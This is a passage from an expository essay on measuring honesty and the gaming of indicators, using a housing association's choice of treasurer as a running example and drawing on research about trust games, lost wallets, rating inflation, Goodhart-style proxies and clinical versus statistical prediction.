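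Researchers disagree about what the survey question measures. Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same procedure and got the same result (*Measuring trust*, 2018). Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues also found that the question did not predict trust in a sample of the British population (*Measuring people's trust*, 2009). But *Trusting the trust game*, a study of 1,052 people representative of the United Kingdom, found that behaviour in the game did predict answers to the question. Johnson and Mislin mention a 2003 study by Ernst Fehr and colleagues in which answers to similar survey questions were related to trust but not to trustworthiness, the reverse of the Harvard result.

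Random error in the game probably isn't the main reason for the conflict. Cloléry, Hollard and colleagues (2022), in *Should we trust measures of trust?*, had people take the same measures twice and found up to 15 per cent noise in the game-based measures. If the 15 per cent is a share of the variance, it would shrink a true correlation by only about 8 per cent.

The Harvard students' trustworthiness also depended on their partners. The partners met before playing, and students returned more to partners they had known longer and less to partners of a different nationality. In 11 of the 12 cases where someone returned nothing, the partners were of different races, although only 59 per cent of all pairs were. Twelve cases is a small sample, but a treasurer who is scrupulous with her friends may still be less so with tenants she doesn't know.

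### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know that someone is studying them. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), avoided this by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, theatres and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant pushed a transparent wallet across the counter, claimed to have found it in the street and left in a hurry. Each wallet held a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then recorded whether the employee emailed the owner.

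Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, the rate rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. When the researchers asked people to guess the American results, only 18 per cent of the public and 29 per cent of academic economists predicted that the rate would rise with the money. The public's average guess was 73 per cent for the empty wallets and 55 per cent for the fullest, while the economists' average guesses fell only slightly as the amount increased.

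Security cameras, the presence of other people and local laws on lost property made no meaningful difference to whether employees reported a wallet, which suggests they weren't acting out of fear of getting caught. The researchers got back more than 98 per cent of the money in the wallets they collected, so employees weren't handing over the wallets and keeping the cash. Cohn and colleagues think people acted partly out of concern for the owner, because a wallet with a key, which is useful only to the owner, was 9.2 percentage points more likely to be reported than one without. They also think people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, since people said in surveys that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it contained.

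The wallet study gives reason to doubt that a bigger temptation is always a harder test. An employee who ignored an empty wallet may have been lazy, and might have made the effort to return one containing $94. But a treasurer could take far more than $94, and the study can't show what happens when a theft would change somebody's life.

The study also tested only counter staff, for whom lost property may be part of the job, and Scientific American points out that it doesn't show what passers-by would do. The researchers counted only emails, so an employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner counted the same as one who stole it. That could explain some of the variation in reporting rates, which ran from 14 to 76 per cent across countries. The rates do seem to capture something real about countries, since Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) found that adding them to existing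 measures improves predictions of economic development and government effectiveness. They are much less informative about individuals, because each employee received only one wallet.

### What a clean record is worth

A committee can learn more about a person from years of her conduct than from whether she returns one lost wallet. How much more depends on how likely someone was to notice any wrongdoing.

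Suppose a committee has 100 applicants who have each looked after a club's money for five years, and 30 of them are thieves. If a thief has a 20 per cent chance of being caught each year, about 10 of the 30 will still have a clean record, and thieves will make up 12 per cent of the applicants with clean records. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, about 27 thieves will have clean records and make up 28 per cent of that group, so the committee learns almost nothing from a clean record. It should find out whether anyone audited the books before it gives an applicant credit for five clean years.

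Thieves don't steal all the time, so a dishonest person can have a clean record. A patient thief may handle small sums properly for years to get access to a large one. Even an ordinary opportunist will behave well while she needs a good reputation, so her record partly reflects how much she had to lose. What she has to lose can change abruptly, for instance if she plans to move abroad.

### Online ratings

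Online marketplaces turn a seller's record into a number. After each sale or job, the buyer rates the seller, often from one to five stars, and later buyers see the average. This helps buyers avoid bad sellers and gives sellers who want future customers a reason to behave well.

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings rose substantially over time in five marketplaces. To find out whether sellers had improved, they examined one of the marketplaces in detail, an online labour market with more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years. In an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise to raters applying lower standards. Some of the rest came from clients being more satisfied.

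They blame the raters' reluctance to harm the person they rate. Suppose the average is 4.0 stars and a client gives 4 for adequate work. Other clients, to be kind, give 5 for the same work, which raises the average to 4.5. A rating of 4 is now below average and could lose the worker her next job, so the first client starts giving 5 too. Each generous rating makes a candid one more harmful to the worker. Because the scale stops at 5, excellent and adequate workers end up with nearly the same score.

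A change in the marketplace's rules supports this explanation. When the marketplace introduced a new form of private feedback, clients were candid, but scores began to inflate when this feedback suddenly became public. Unlike in the earlier accounts of gaming, the clients distorted the scores themselves, out of kindness, without the workers having to do anything.

Sellers can also influence their own ratings through the prices they set. *Harvesting Ratings* sets out a model in which buyers rate value for money. A new seller with poor goods can charge very little at first, collect good ratings and benefit from them later, because future buyers can't tell whether the ratings reflect the quality or the discount. She can instead copy the high prices that good sellers charge to signal quality.

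Inflated ratings can still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type was above 95 per cent. That figure comes from the model, and they don't appear to have checked it against sellers whose honesty was known independently. But high averages could hide useful differences. Suppose good sellers get one star from 1 per cent of buyers, bad sellers get one star from 10 per cent, and all other buyers give five. The averages are 4.96 and 4.60, which both look excellent, but a good seller has a 78 per cent chance of completing 25 sales without a one-star rating, compared with 7 per cent for a bad one.

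References for a treasurer are probably inflated in the same way. A former employer who writes a lukewarm reference harms the applicant and gains nothing, and she knows that most other employers write warm ones. The committee will therefore learn little from praise. It may learn more if it asks for the reference in confidence and takes even a mild reservation seriously.

### When control backfires

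A separate objection to checking is that people may behave worse when they feel controlled, even if the checks are perfectly accurate and nobody tries to game them.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). In one version of the experiment, one person, the agent, has 120 units of money and can transfer any number of them to another person, the principal, who receives two units for each unit transferred. Before the agent decides, the principal can either force her to transfer at least 10 or leave her free. Some agents gave less when the principal forced them than when he left them free, and overall this loss outweighed the benefit of ruling out the lowest transfers.

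Whether control helps depends on how many people take offence at it. In a hypothetical group of ten agents, three transfer nothing when left free and seven transfer 20, for an average of 14. A minimum of 10 forces the three to transfer 10, which raises the average to 17 if nobody takes offence. Each of the seven who reacts by cutting her transfer to the minimum lowers the average by 1. Control therefore raises the average if at most two of them react, leaves it unchanged if three do, and lowers it if four or more do.

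Attempts to repeat the experiment have mostly found that some people react this way, but not that they do enough damage to make control a mistake. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with a minimum of 10 in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They also observed hidden costs, but subtitled their paper "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions with 476 participants and largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to significantly undermine the effect of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from several countries as mixed, with different shares of people averse to control. So far, these results suggest that hidden costs are a reason to expect less from control, but only sometimes a reason to avoid it. Much of this work comes from one small group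 of researchers, so more independent replications would help.

A forced minimum also differs somewhat from monitoring. The principal in the experiment singles out one agent and limits her choices, whereas under a rating system she chooses and others learn what she did. Kuwabara (2015) found that recalling their eBay feedback scores made people more trusting and more trustworthy. He connects this with the diffuse way reputation works, through many people's judgements instead of one person's orders. By the same reasoning, a treasurer may resent an audit that the chairman orders in her second week but not mind a yearly one that the rules require of everyone.

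Some philosophers worry instead that anyone who monitors another person closely enough doesn't really trust her (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That may be true, but it is an objection to an audit only if the members want trust for its own sake. On O'Neill's view, they should want to trust a treasurer who deserves it, and an audit can help them find out whether theirs does.

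Strict control makes this harder to find out. In the example with ten agents, a principal who imposes the minimum can't tell a selfish person who transfers 10 because she has to from a generous one who transfers 10 because she is offended. Similarly, if every payment needs two signatures, a treasurer's clean record won't show what she would do alone. The members may accept that if they mainly want the money to be safe, but it limits what they can say about her if another club later asks for a reference.

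## Making an indicator harder to game

The housing association can't stop applicants from wanting to look honest, but it can decide how much they know about the selection and how much depends on each part of it. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses several ways to do this, including keeping the measure secret, leaving part of it to chance, using several measures, and choosing the measure after people have acted. Secrecy, chance and late choice mainly counter adversarial effects, where people deliberately game the measure. They don't reduce random error or improve a test that was poor from the start. Using several measures can help with those problems too.

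### Secrecy

People can't tailor their behaviour to a measure they don't know about. School exams rely on this, since pupils know the subject but not the questions. Manheim thinks secrecy works best when people understand the goal but can't easily guess the measure. If an applicant knows that the committee will look into how she has handled money, but not where it will look, she has a reason to handle money well everywhere.

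Keeping an indicator secret makes it less fair and harder to trust. A rejected applicant who can't find out how the committee judged her can't correct a mistake in her file or show that the committee favoured somebody else. The law also sometimes requires openness.

Secrets also wear out. Each appointment gives later applicants a clue about what the committee wanted, and someone on the committee may tell a friend. Manheim therefore recommends secret measures mainly for a single use, as when examiners write a new paper every year. An honesty questionnaire has the further problem that hiding the questions until the day doesn't hide which answers look good. Someone who has never seen the item about stealing a million dollars still knows what to say. (Forced-choice tests try to hide this too, with limited success.)

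### Randomisation

Suppose each applicant has six years of receipts from a club, and the committee will appoint anyone whose receipts look right. As in the earlier example, the post is worth £5,000 to a thief. Her real receipts would expose her, but a forger will replace them for £1,000 per year of receipts. If the committee always inspects the latest year, she buys one forgery and gains £4,000. If it picks one of the six years at random on the day, each forged year raises her chance of getting the post by one in six. That is worth about £833 to her, less than the forgery costs, so she loses money by forging even though the committee still reads only one year of receipts.

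The draw may pick one honest applicant's tidiest year and another's messiest, which people tend to see as unfair. Randomising the weights on different measures also stops the committee from giving the most weight to what it thinks matters most. The protection fails if faking everything costs little more than faking one thing. If a forger produced all six years for £1,500, for example, the thief would be £3,500 ahead.

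Random selection can also counter extremal effects, where the highest scores are the least trustworthy. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, mention a proposal for machines that choose at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. This gives up some of the benefit, and it depends on knowing which ordinary options are safe. The committee could likewise draw lots among everyone above a pass mark. But a pass mark can itself become a target. Manheim gives the example of a legal limit on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the limit as they could.

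### Several indicators at once

Averaging two tests with separate noise halves the variance of the noise. If nobody games them, the correlation with honesty rises from 0.71 to 0.82, which is a good remedy for the regressional effect. Gaming doesn't average out in the same way. In the earlier model, M = G + sA + noise, suppose again that honesty, gaming skill and noise are independent and each have a variance of 1. If the same gaming skill inflates both scores, their average has a correlation with honesty of

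1/√(1.5 + s²).

If the tests take unrelated skills to game, half of the variance from gaming also averages out, and the correlation is 1/√(1.5 + s²/2).

| s | One test | Two tests, same gaming skill | Two tests, unrelated gaming skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

When s is 2, a second test of the same kind helps little. Even an unlimited number of them would raise the correlation only to 0.45, because they would remove all of the noise but none of the gaming. That limit falls to zero if less honest people are also better at gaming, with the correlation of −0.5 used earlier. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on tests.

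A second indicator that nobody can game helps more, but only with the right weights. Suppose the committee has an old record of each applicant's conduct, with as much noise as the test but no gaming. By itself, the record has a correlation of 0.71 with honesty. When s is 2, averaging the record equally with the test lowers the correlation to 0.63, while putting five-sixths of the weight on the record and one-sixth on the test raises it to 0.74.

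The table keeps s fixed, but if each test takes a separate effort to game, applicants will probably game each one less, because each counts for only half. Thomas and Uminsky quote Andrew Likierman, who argued in *Harvard Business Review* that it is much harder to game several measures at once. His example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including integrity and quality of work. A lawyer can't raise all seven scores by padding a timesheet, but if one partner judges most of the criteria, a charming lawyer might raise several scores at once.

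Extra measures also help when a proxy leaves something out. If a school's score covers only reading and arithmetic, science and art don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of the missing subjects would reduce the pressure to drop them.

Each added measure gives applicants more to understand and the committee more to protect. Combining the measures into a single score can also mislead. Suppose auditors found errors in 3 of Ann's 10 large accounts and neither of her 2 small ones, and in 1 of Ben's 2 large accounts and 1 of his 10 small ones. Ann had a lower error rate for both sizes of account, yet overall the auditors found errors in 3 of her 12 accounts and only 2 of Ben's 12. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Manheim cites a case of it in comparisons of educational results. Thomas and Uminsky advise people to resist reducing many measures to one number.

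### Choosing the measure afterwards

If the committee settles its criteria only after people have applied, nobody can leak them beforehand. It can also look for and respond to signs of gaming. For example, if thirty applicants give the same odd answer from the same coaching book, it can drop that question. Applicants who expect this have less reason to buy the book.

But this method can replace gaming by applicants with gaming by the committee, because whoever chooses the measure can pick one that favours a particular applicant. Suppose the chairman has a favourite among ten applicants and can use any one of five unrelated measures. If she is no better than the others, she has a one-in-ten chance of coming top on each measure, and a 41 per cent chance of coming top on at least one. He may not notice that he is choosing the measure to suit her, because people easily find reasons for a decision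 they have already made.

Manheim suggests publishing a list of measures in advance, then letting someone with no stake in the decision drop or reweight measures but not add any. This makes favouritism harder, but it also lets applicants prepare for the listed measures, which weakens the protection against gaming.

### Qualitative accounts and outside review

Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining measures with qualitative accounts and involving the people a measure will affect, from the design stage onward. People can't foresee everything that will go wrong, so they can't choose in advance all the measures that would reveal it.

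In the 2000s, English hospitals had to meet a target for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent said they had waited less than that. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Patients can misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 21 percentage points was a good reason to investigate, and nobody could have found it from the official figures alone.

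Thomas and Uminsky mostly give evidence of measures going wrong, and don't test whether their remedies work. Personal judgement also has weaknesses. Manheim warns that people flatter those who rate them, and that peer ratings can lead to backstabbing when one person's gain is another's loss. A charming thief may well do better in an interview than on a form. The association will get the most useful accounts from people who have worked with an applicant on money matters and whom she didn't choose.

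Thomas and Uminsky rely on an argument by Tom Slee when they discuss outside review. A company whose algorithm people are gaming has to limit what users may do, but it also has a financial interest in where it sets the limits. Slee suggests that journalists without that interest would be better placed to deal with the ethical problems of Facebook's news feed.

*A Silicon Valley love triangle* reports that even outside audits of automated hiring tools often cover only a narrow range of concerns that the developer set in advance, usually bias by race or gender. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* adds that auditors have many frameworks but little technical guidance, so they have to define their own scope. A tool could pass a narrow audit and still be useless for judging honesty, so if the association hires an outside reviewer, it should let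 her decide what to inspect.

### Giving a score less weight than it seems to deserve

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a committee that expects gaming should usually give scores less weight than their accuracy after gaming would justify, because putting more weight on scores leads people to game them more.

In a simple version of their model, the committee estimates each applicant's honesty by multiplying her score by a weight, w. There is no random noise, so without gaming the score would equal her honesty. Applicants add points in proportion to w and to their gaming skill, which makes the score G + wA. If honesty and gaming skill are unrelated and both have a variance of 1, events might go like this:

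1. The committee has seen only scores from people with nothing at stake, which were perfectly accurate, so it sets w at 1.
2. Applicants start gaming. Honesty now accounts for half of the variance in scores, so the best weight for reading them is 0.5.
3. The committee lowers w to 0.5. Applicants game less, and the best weight for reading the new scores rises to 0.8.
4. After more rounds of adjustment, w settles at 0.68, where it matches the accuracy of the scores that it produces.

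The committee does better by committing itself to a weight of 0.59 before anyone applies than by using 0.68, even though 0.68 best fits the scores applicants get under that weight. The last column of the table gives the average squared difference between estimated and true honesty, which in this example is (1 − w)² + w⁴ for a weight w.

| Weight the committee uses | Weight that would best fit the resulting scores | Average squared error |
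|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 0.59, the committee deliberately underuses the scores, which adds 0.03 to the error. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which cuts the error by 0.06. This works more generally because setting the weight slightly below the best fit, here 0.68, barely worsens the committee's reading of the scores, while the reduction in gaming lowers the error straight away.

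The committee has to keep its word. Once the scores are in, it will be tempted to use 0.74, and if applicants expect it to give in, they will game more from the start. The committee also needs some influence over how much applicants game. If they are preparing for a test that a hundred associations use, one committee's restraint will hardly change their behaviour, and the committee will lose information. For this reason, Frankel and Kartik expect colleges that compete with one another to rely too heavily on test scores.

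The best weight in their model is above zero. At a weight of 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.81, and only 0.0001 of that remaining error comes from gaming. The best weight stays above zero even if less honest people are better at gaming, unless the correlation between honesty and gaming ability is exactly −1. With a correlation of −0.5, their formula gives a best weight of 0.56, while a committee that kept adjusting would settle at 0.76. Committing to 0.56 reduces the error from 0.53 to 0.43, a bigger gain than before.

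These results assume that the score tracks honesty when nothing depends on it, and that gaming fades away as the score's weight does. The second assumption fails if the post goes to the top scorer, or if the score is only a tie-breaker but ties are common, because a score with little official weight can then determine who gets the post. Frankel and Kartik also leave out the cost of running the test, which could justify dropping a test that has very little value.

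The advice can reverse. A school may want to raise the weight on a test because it wants pupils to study, and an employer may value the ability to do well under pressure. In the example where the two traits are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the committee should put more weight on the score than an adjustment like the 0.68 one would suggest if gaming skill makes up more than about 38 per cent of what it is looking for, though a housing association has little use for that skill in a treasurer.

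The same logic suggests that a decision-maker with several indicators should cut the weight most on the ones people can manipulate most easily. Frankel and Kartik give the example of credit scores. If the length of someone's credit history is harder to change than how much of her credit limit she is using, the score should rely relatively more on the history.

### Replacing a measure, and stopping

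The longer a measure stays in place, the more time people have to learn its weaknesses. Replacing it every few years makes old coaching books useless, and Manheim notes that the novelty of a new data source can hold off gaming for a while. He advises designers to set a date for reviewing each measure and to watch for side effects in the meantime, such as a fall in repeat sales when a bonus has made salespeople too pushy. Replacement can also help with extremal effects if people drop a proxy before they push it beyond the range where it works. But each new test needs its own validation, and its scores are hard to compare with those from the old one.

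It is hard to know when to change proxies. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method of switching proxies requires too much knowledge of the goal, but a weaker form of this objection applies to his own suggestion of stopping when things get worse. Using several proxies doesn't remove the problem either, because all of them may miss the same thing.

The housing association would struggle to notice if its test became less reliable, because it appoints a treasurer only every few years and can't tell an undetected thief from an honest treasurer. Suppose instead that 200 associations use the same test and share their results, and that auditors normally catch four of their treasurers stealing in a year. If the auditors catch eight the next year, the test may have stopped working. But chance alone would produce a count that high about one year in twenty, and stricter auditing could also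 explain it.

Neth's objection has less force where it is practical to measure the goal well in a few cases but not in all of them. The 200 associations could pay for a thorough surprise audit of 20 treasurers chosen at random and compare the findings with the treasurers' old test scores. The audits would still miss thefts that left no trace, and because so few treasurers steal, the associations would need several years of audits to learn much about the test.

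### Choosing the treasurer

For a single appointment, the committee should probably rely mostly on evidence that applicants can no longer change. It can announce that it wants someone who will keep the tenants' money safe and account for it honestly, and that it will inspect applicants' past accounts. It doesn't have to say which year, and can pick one at random on the day.

The committee can keep the written test but give it a small weight, set in the rules before anyone applies. It can also choose two people who have handled money alongside each applicant and ask them for confidential accounts of how she worked. If gaming is as heavy as in the example where s is 2, and these accounts are as good as the old record in that example, a weight of about one-sixth for the test would be reasonable. The committee shouldn't promise the post to the top scorer. If coaching has clearly spoiled a question,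 someone who knows none of the applicants could have the power to remove it, but not to add another.

Before the association announces any of this, a member could spend an evening working out how a thief would get the job, which Manheim calls pre-gaming. She might realise that a thief would omit the club she stole from. The committee could then ask for a full history of the applicant's posts and check the gaps. This would still be hard on an honest applicant who has never kept anyone's accounts. The association might let such an applicant look after a small fund for a year and then have an auditor check it.

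## Does the risk of gaming justify giving up imperfect indicators?

The plan for choosing a treasurer keeps the written test but gives it little weight. Some members may wonder why the association should keep it at all. Applicants can study for it, and in the worst case it favours the people the members most want to avoid. The members could instead decide by meeting the applicants and talking to people who know them.

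### Muller's case against metric fixation

The historian Jerry Muller makes the best-known case against performance figures in his book *The Tyranny of Metrics*. According to *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation* in strategy+business, he became interested in metrics as head of a university history department, where he spent more and more time compiling data that nobody read. Someone once urged him to add statistical appendices to a report so that it wouldn't look less rigorous than other departments' reports.

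Muller (2018) criticises what he calls metric fixation, the belief that organisations can and should replace experienced judgement with standardised numbers, and that the best way to motivate staff is to reward or punish them by those numbers. He argues that this invites gaming. If police officers win promotion when serious crime in their district falls, some will leave crimes unrecorded or record them as minor offences. If surgeons' results become public, some surgeons will turn away the patients most likely to die.

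Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 routine patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 10 difficult ones, of whom 30 per cent die. Her overall death rate is 4.8 per cent. If she refuses the difficult patients, it falls to 2 per cent. But if 8 of those 10 die without the operation, when only 3 would have died with it, her refusal leads to five more deaths.

Muller also discusses Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which began to publicise and later penalise high rates of hospital readmission. Readmissions fell, but about half of the fall came from hospitals treating returning patients as outpatients. This is a serious distortion, but some of the other half may have been a real improvement.

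Measures can also do damage when nobody games them. Danaher (2018), in *Measuring What Matters*, separates Muller's complaints about gaming from his complaints about distortion, which include measuring whatever is easiest to measure and counting inputs instead of results. Danaher, an academic, says universities pay close attention to how much research funding he wins and much less to what he does with it. He also admits to spending hours comparing his publication count with his colleagues', and to publishing papers he thinks needed more work.

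In an essay for Aeon, Muller adds that performance figures discourage people from taking risks. The intelligence analysts who found Osama bin Laden worked for years without results, so any measure of their output would have been zero until they succeeded. A team that was never going to find him would have had the same score, so managers would have needed some other way to tell which team deserved patience.

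Most of these costs fall on organisations that measure their staff all the time. A committee that tests applicants once every few years will not exhaust anyone with paperwork or discourage innovation. Gaming is the part of Muller's case that applies most directly to such a committee.

Muller concludes that the issue is "not one of metrics versus judgment, but metrics as informing judgment", so his argument does not justify giving up the honesty test altogether.

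### When a measure replaces what people care about

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a danger that doesn't depend on anyone cheating. Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. An institution or device presents her with a simplified version of them, usually a number, which then comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own circumstances.

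His opening example is a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached the step goals on their fitness trackers. They gave up things they would probably have said mattered more than their step counts, even though nobody was paying them to walk. They weren't faking their steps, and the trackers may have counted perfectly.

Nguyen also uses Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on rankings of American law schools. Before a magazine began to publish the rankings, students often had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because some schools specialised in research, some in corporate work and some in helping poor communities. Afterwards, most students seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. The schools changed too, but Nguyen distinguishes them from the students, many of whom seemed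 to care about the rank itself. An administrator who chases a ranking because donations depend on it may be responding to a bad incentive without changing her values.

Nguyen doubts that looking for a better measure will work, because large institutions need measures that people with little shared background can apply in the same way everywhere. In an example he borrows from the historian Theodore Porter, English officials once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so a hide of fertile valley was smaller than a hide of poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but acreage does not show how many people the land can feed, however accurately it is measured.

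Nguyen extends the argument in his book *The Score* (2026), where he also asks why people enjoy scores in games. In *We’re All Being Played By Metrics* (2026), a Science Friday interview about the book, he suggests that people can choose a game they like and forget the points afterwards, but can't easily escape the measures used at work. He describes a pastor whose church kept a leaderboard of baptisms. The pastor noticed that he was writing livelier sermons to attract newcomers and paying less attention to his congregation's spiritual growth.

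But Nguyen calls hatred of metrics "a cheap way out", because the lack of context that limits metrics also makes them useful. His definition of value capture excludes people who use a measure as a tool and regularly ask whether it is serving their purpose. The definition therefore does not apply to a committee that treats the test as one fallible piece of evidence about honesty.

The committee could still fall into value capture without noticing. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a tracker to get healthier and found years later that they had forgotten about health. He also describes a form of value capture in which people still state their old values but use the measure to apply them. The association's members might still say they want an honest treasurer, but judge whether the last appointment was a good one by looking up her score.

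### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that proxies create a dilemma for anyone who makes decisions by maximising something. A function that captured everything we care about would be far too complicated to write down, but maximising a narrow one, such as income, will eventually make things worse if the conditions described earlier hold. He thinks this is a problem for cost-benefit analysis and for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, because both rely on proxies for what matters.

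Neth considers a solution that decision theory seems to offer. If someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, for instance if she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she acts as if she were maximising some function, even though nobody has written it down. Neth replies that consistency doesn't guarantee good aims, since a treasurer who always preferred stealing more to stealing less could satisfy every consistency condition.

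The housing association would still face the dilemma if it gave up the test. A committee that appoints whoever impresses it most is maximising its own impression of the candidates, which also leaves things out. The dilemma applies to any stand-in for what we care about, numerical or not, so it isn't a reason to prefer an interview to a test.

Neth doesn't recommend giving up proxies either. He accepts that they can improve things for a while and may be fine if people don't optimise them too hard. Choosing one treasurer from thirty applicants puts much less pressure on a score than training a machine to maximise it, although the applicants add to that pressure by trying to raise their scores.

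### Questions for people who won't measure

Davies used to put three questions to people who said they supported affirmative action for women and minorities but opposed quotas. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, they go roughly as follows:

1. If you never measure who gets into university, how can you claim to care about it?
2. If you measure it but do nothing about the result, how can you claim to care about it?
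3. If you measure it and act when the result is unsatisfactory, how is that different from a quota?

Davies admits that he asks these questions partly to annoy people and that the argument doesn't apply everywhere. The first question is unfair to a parent who cares whether her children are kind but has never measured it, because she sees them every day. He thinks numbers become hard to avoid when an organisation grows too large for its manager to keep track of in her head. The members of a six-flat housing association might know their treasurer well enough to do without numbers, but staff at a university with 30,000 applicants can't tell from personal acquaintance whether they are turning away one group unfairly.

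A quota fixes the result in advance, but people can also respond to a worrying figure by looking for its cause. A university that sees few of its new students come from poor families might find that few such students applied, or that its interviewers preferred applicants who talked like themselves. These problems call for different remedies, and a quota might fix neither.

Another defence of measures is that when data are missing, decisions tend to depend on whom people know and trust. The Conversation's *All academic metrics are flawed, but some are useful* makes this argument and compares two university sports. In squash, a player who thought he deserved a place in the team could challenge someone for it. In rowing, nobody could be sure who was best, and people who missed selection sometimes suspected that the choice was unfair. A rowing machine that measured strength settled many of the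 arguments, although the coach never picked a crew on its readings alone.

Michael Schrage goes further in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, arguing that organisations harm themselves by caring too little about metrics, not too much. He says their leaders adopt whatever indicators are available and don't learn from them, while companies such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba think hard about what to measure. He also expects more data to let people measure things they can't measure now.

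Schrage has a point about careless leaders, since many of Muller's examples involve measures that someone could have seen were easy to game. But he names successful companies that use metrics intensively without comparing them with failed ones that did the same. He also quotes Alibaba's chief executive as saying that the company would be finished if it did things just for the sake of its indicators, which sounds closer to Muller. And if every failure shows that leaders used metrics badly, no failure could ever count against metrics. (TCS, a technology services company, collaborated on the series in which the article appeared, so its sponsor had an interest in the subject.)

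### If every measure is a proxy

The claim that every measurement is a proxy can support keeping imperfect measures, though it might seem to support giving them up. Suppose a member says that the association should drop the honesty test because it is only a proxy, and applicants can game proxies. Another member replies that references, interviews and past accounts are proxies too. If being a proxy disqualified the test, it would disqualify those as well, so it can't be a reason to drop the test in particular.

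This reply defeats the blanket objection if both members use "proxy" in the same sense, but it doesn't show that the test is any good. A jury shouldn't reject a witness just because she is fallible, since every witness is, but it may reject her because she was drunk and a hundred metres away. Similarly, the member who dislikes the test can replace her general objection with a specific one, such as that applicants can buy the answers for £20 or that the test barely predicts theft.

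The reply also assumes that the association must rely on some indicator, when it could draw lots instead. A lottery is not a proxy for honesty, and nobody can game it if the members run it fairly. It doesn't help find an honest treasurer, but it is better than a test that favours dishonest ones. The association therefore can't justify keeping an indicator that does worse than chance by pointing out that all indicators are proxies.

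The decision depends on how the test compares with whatever would replace it. Personal judgement also relies on indicators, and people who miss this sometimes overlook the comparison. A member who trusts an applicant after meeting her has inferred honesty from her manner and answers. An applicant can practise both, and a confidence trickster may have practised them for years.

Judgement is also harder to check than a test. Associations that share a test can pool their audit results to see whether it works, but they can't do this with impressions that nobody wrote down. A member who remembers warming to a treasurer who turned out well, but has forgotten those she warmed to who turned out badly, will overrate her ability to judge character.

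### Judgement against formulas

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies comparing the predictions of trained people with those of simple formulas, on questions such as how well students would do or whether prisoners would offend again. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of the studies.

Grove and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and people did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest they were about equal. People did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews.

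One reason is that a formula gives each piece of evidence the same weight every time. A committee member may give untidy accounts a lot of weight on Monday and very little on Thursday, when she likes the applicant. This inconsistency adds random error to her judgments, much as noise does to test scores.

Meehl himself raised an exception. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema on most Fridays, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions where there are none, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

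These studies compare ways of combining evidence, so they don't show that tests are better than interviews. A formula can combine interviewers' ratings as easily as test scores. The association could have each member rate every applicant on the same five points and then add up the ratings, without using a written test.

They also provide little evidence about gaming. A psychiatric patient usually doesn't know the formula that predicts her recovery and gains nothing from a better score, but an applicant who knows how the committee adds up points has a reason to work on whichever are easiest to fake. An experienced interviewer might notice faking that a fixed formula wouldn't detect, although the average results give no reason to assume this.

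Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested interviews more directly in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*. Students predicted other students' grades from their earlier grades and current courses. For some predictions, they also interviewed the person, asking whatever they liked. Their predictions were more accurate without the interview. The interview gave them a lot of information that had little to do with grades, and this apparently distracted them from the earlier grades, which were a good guide.

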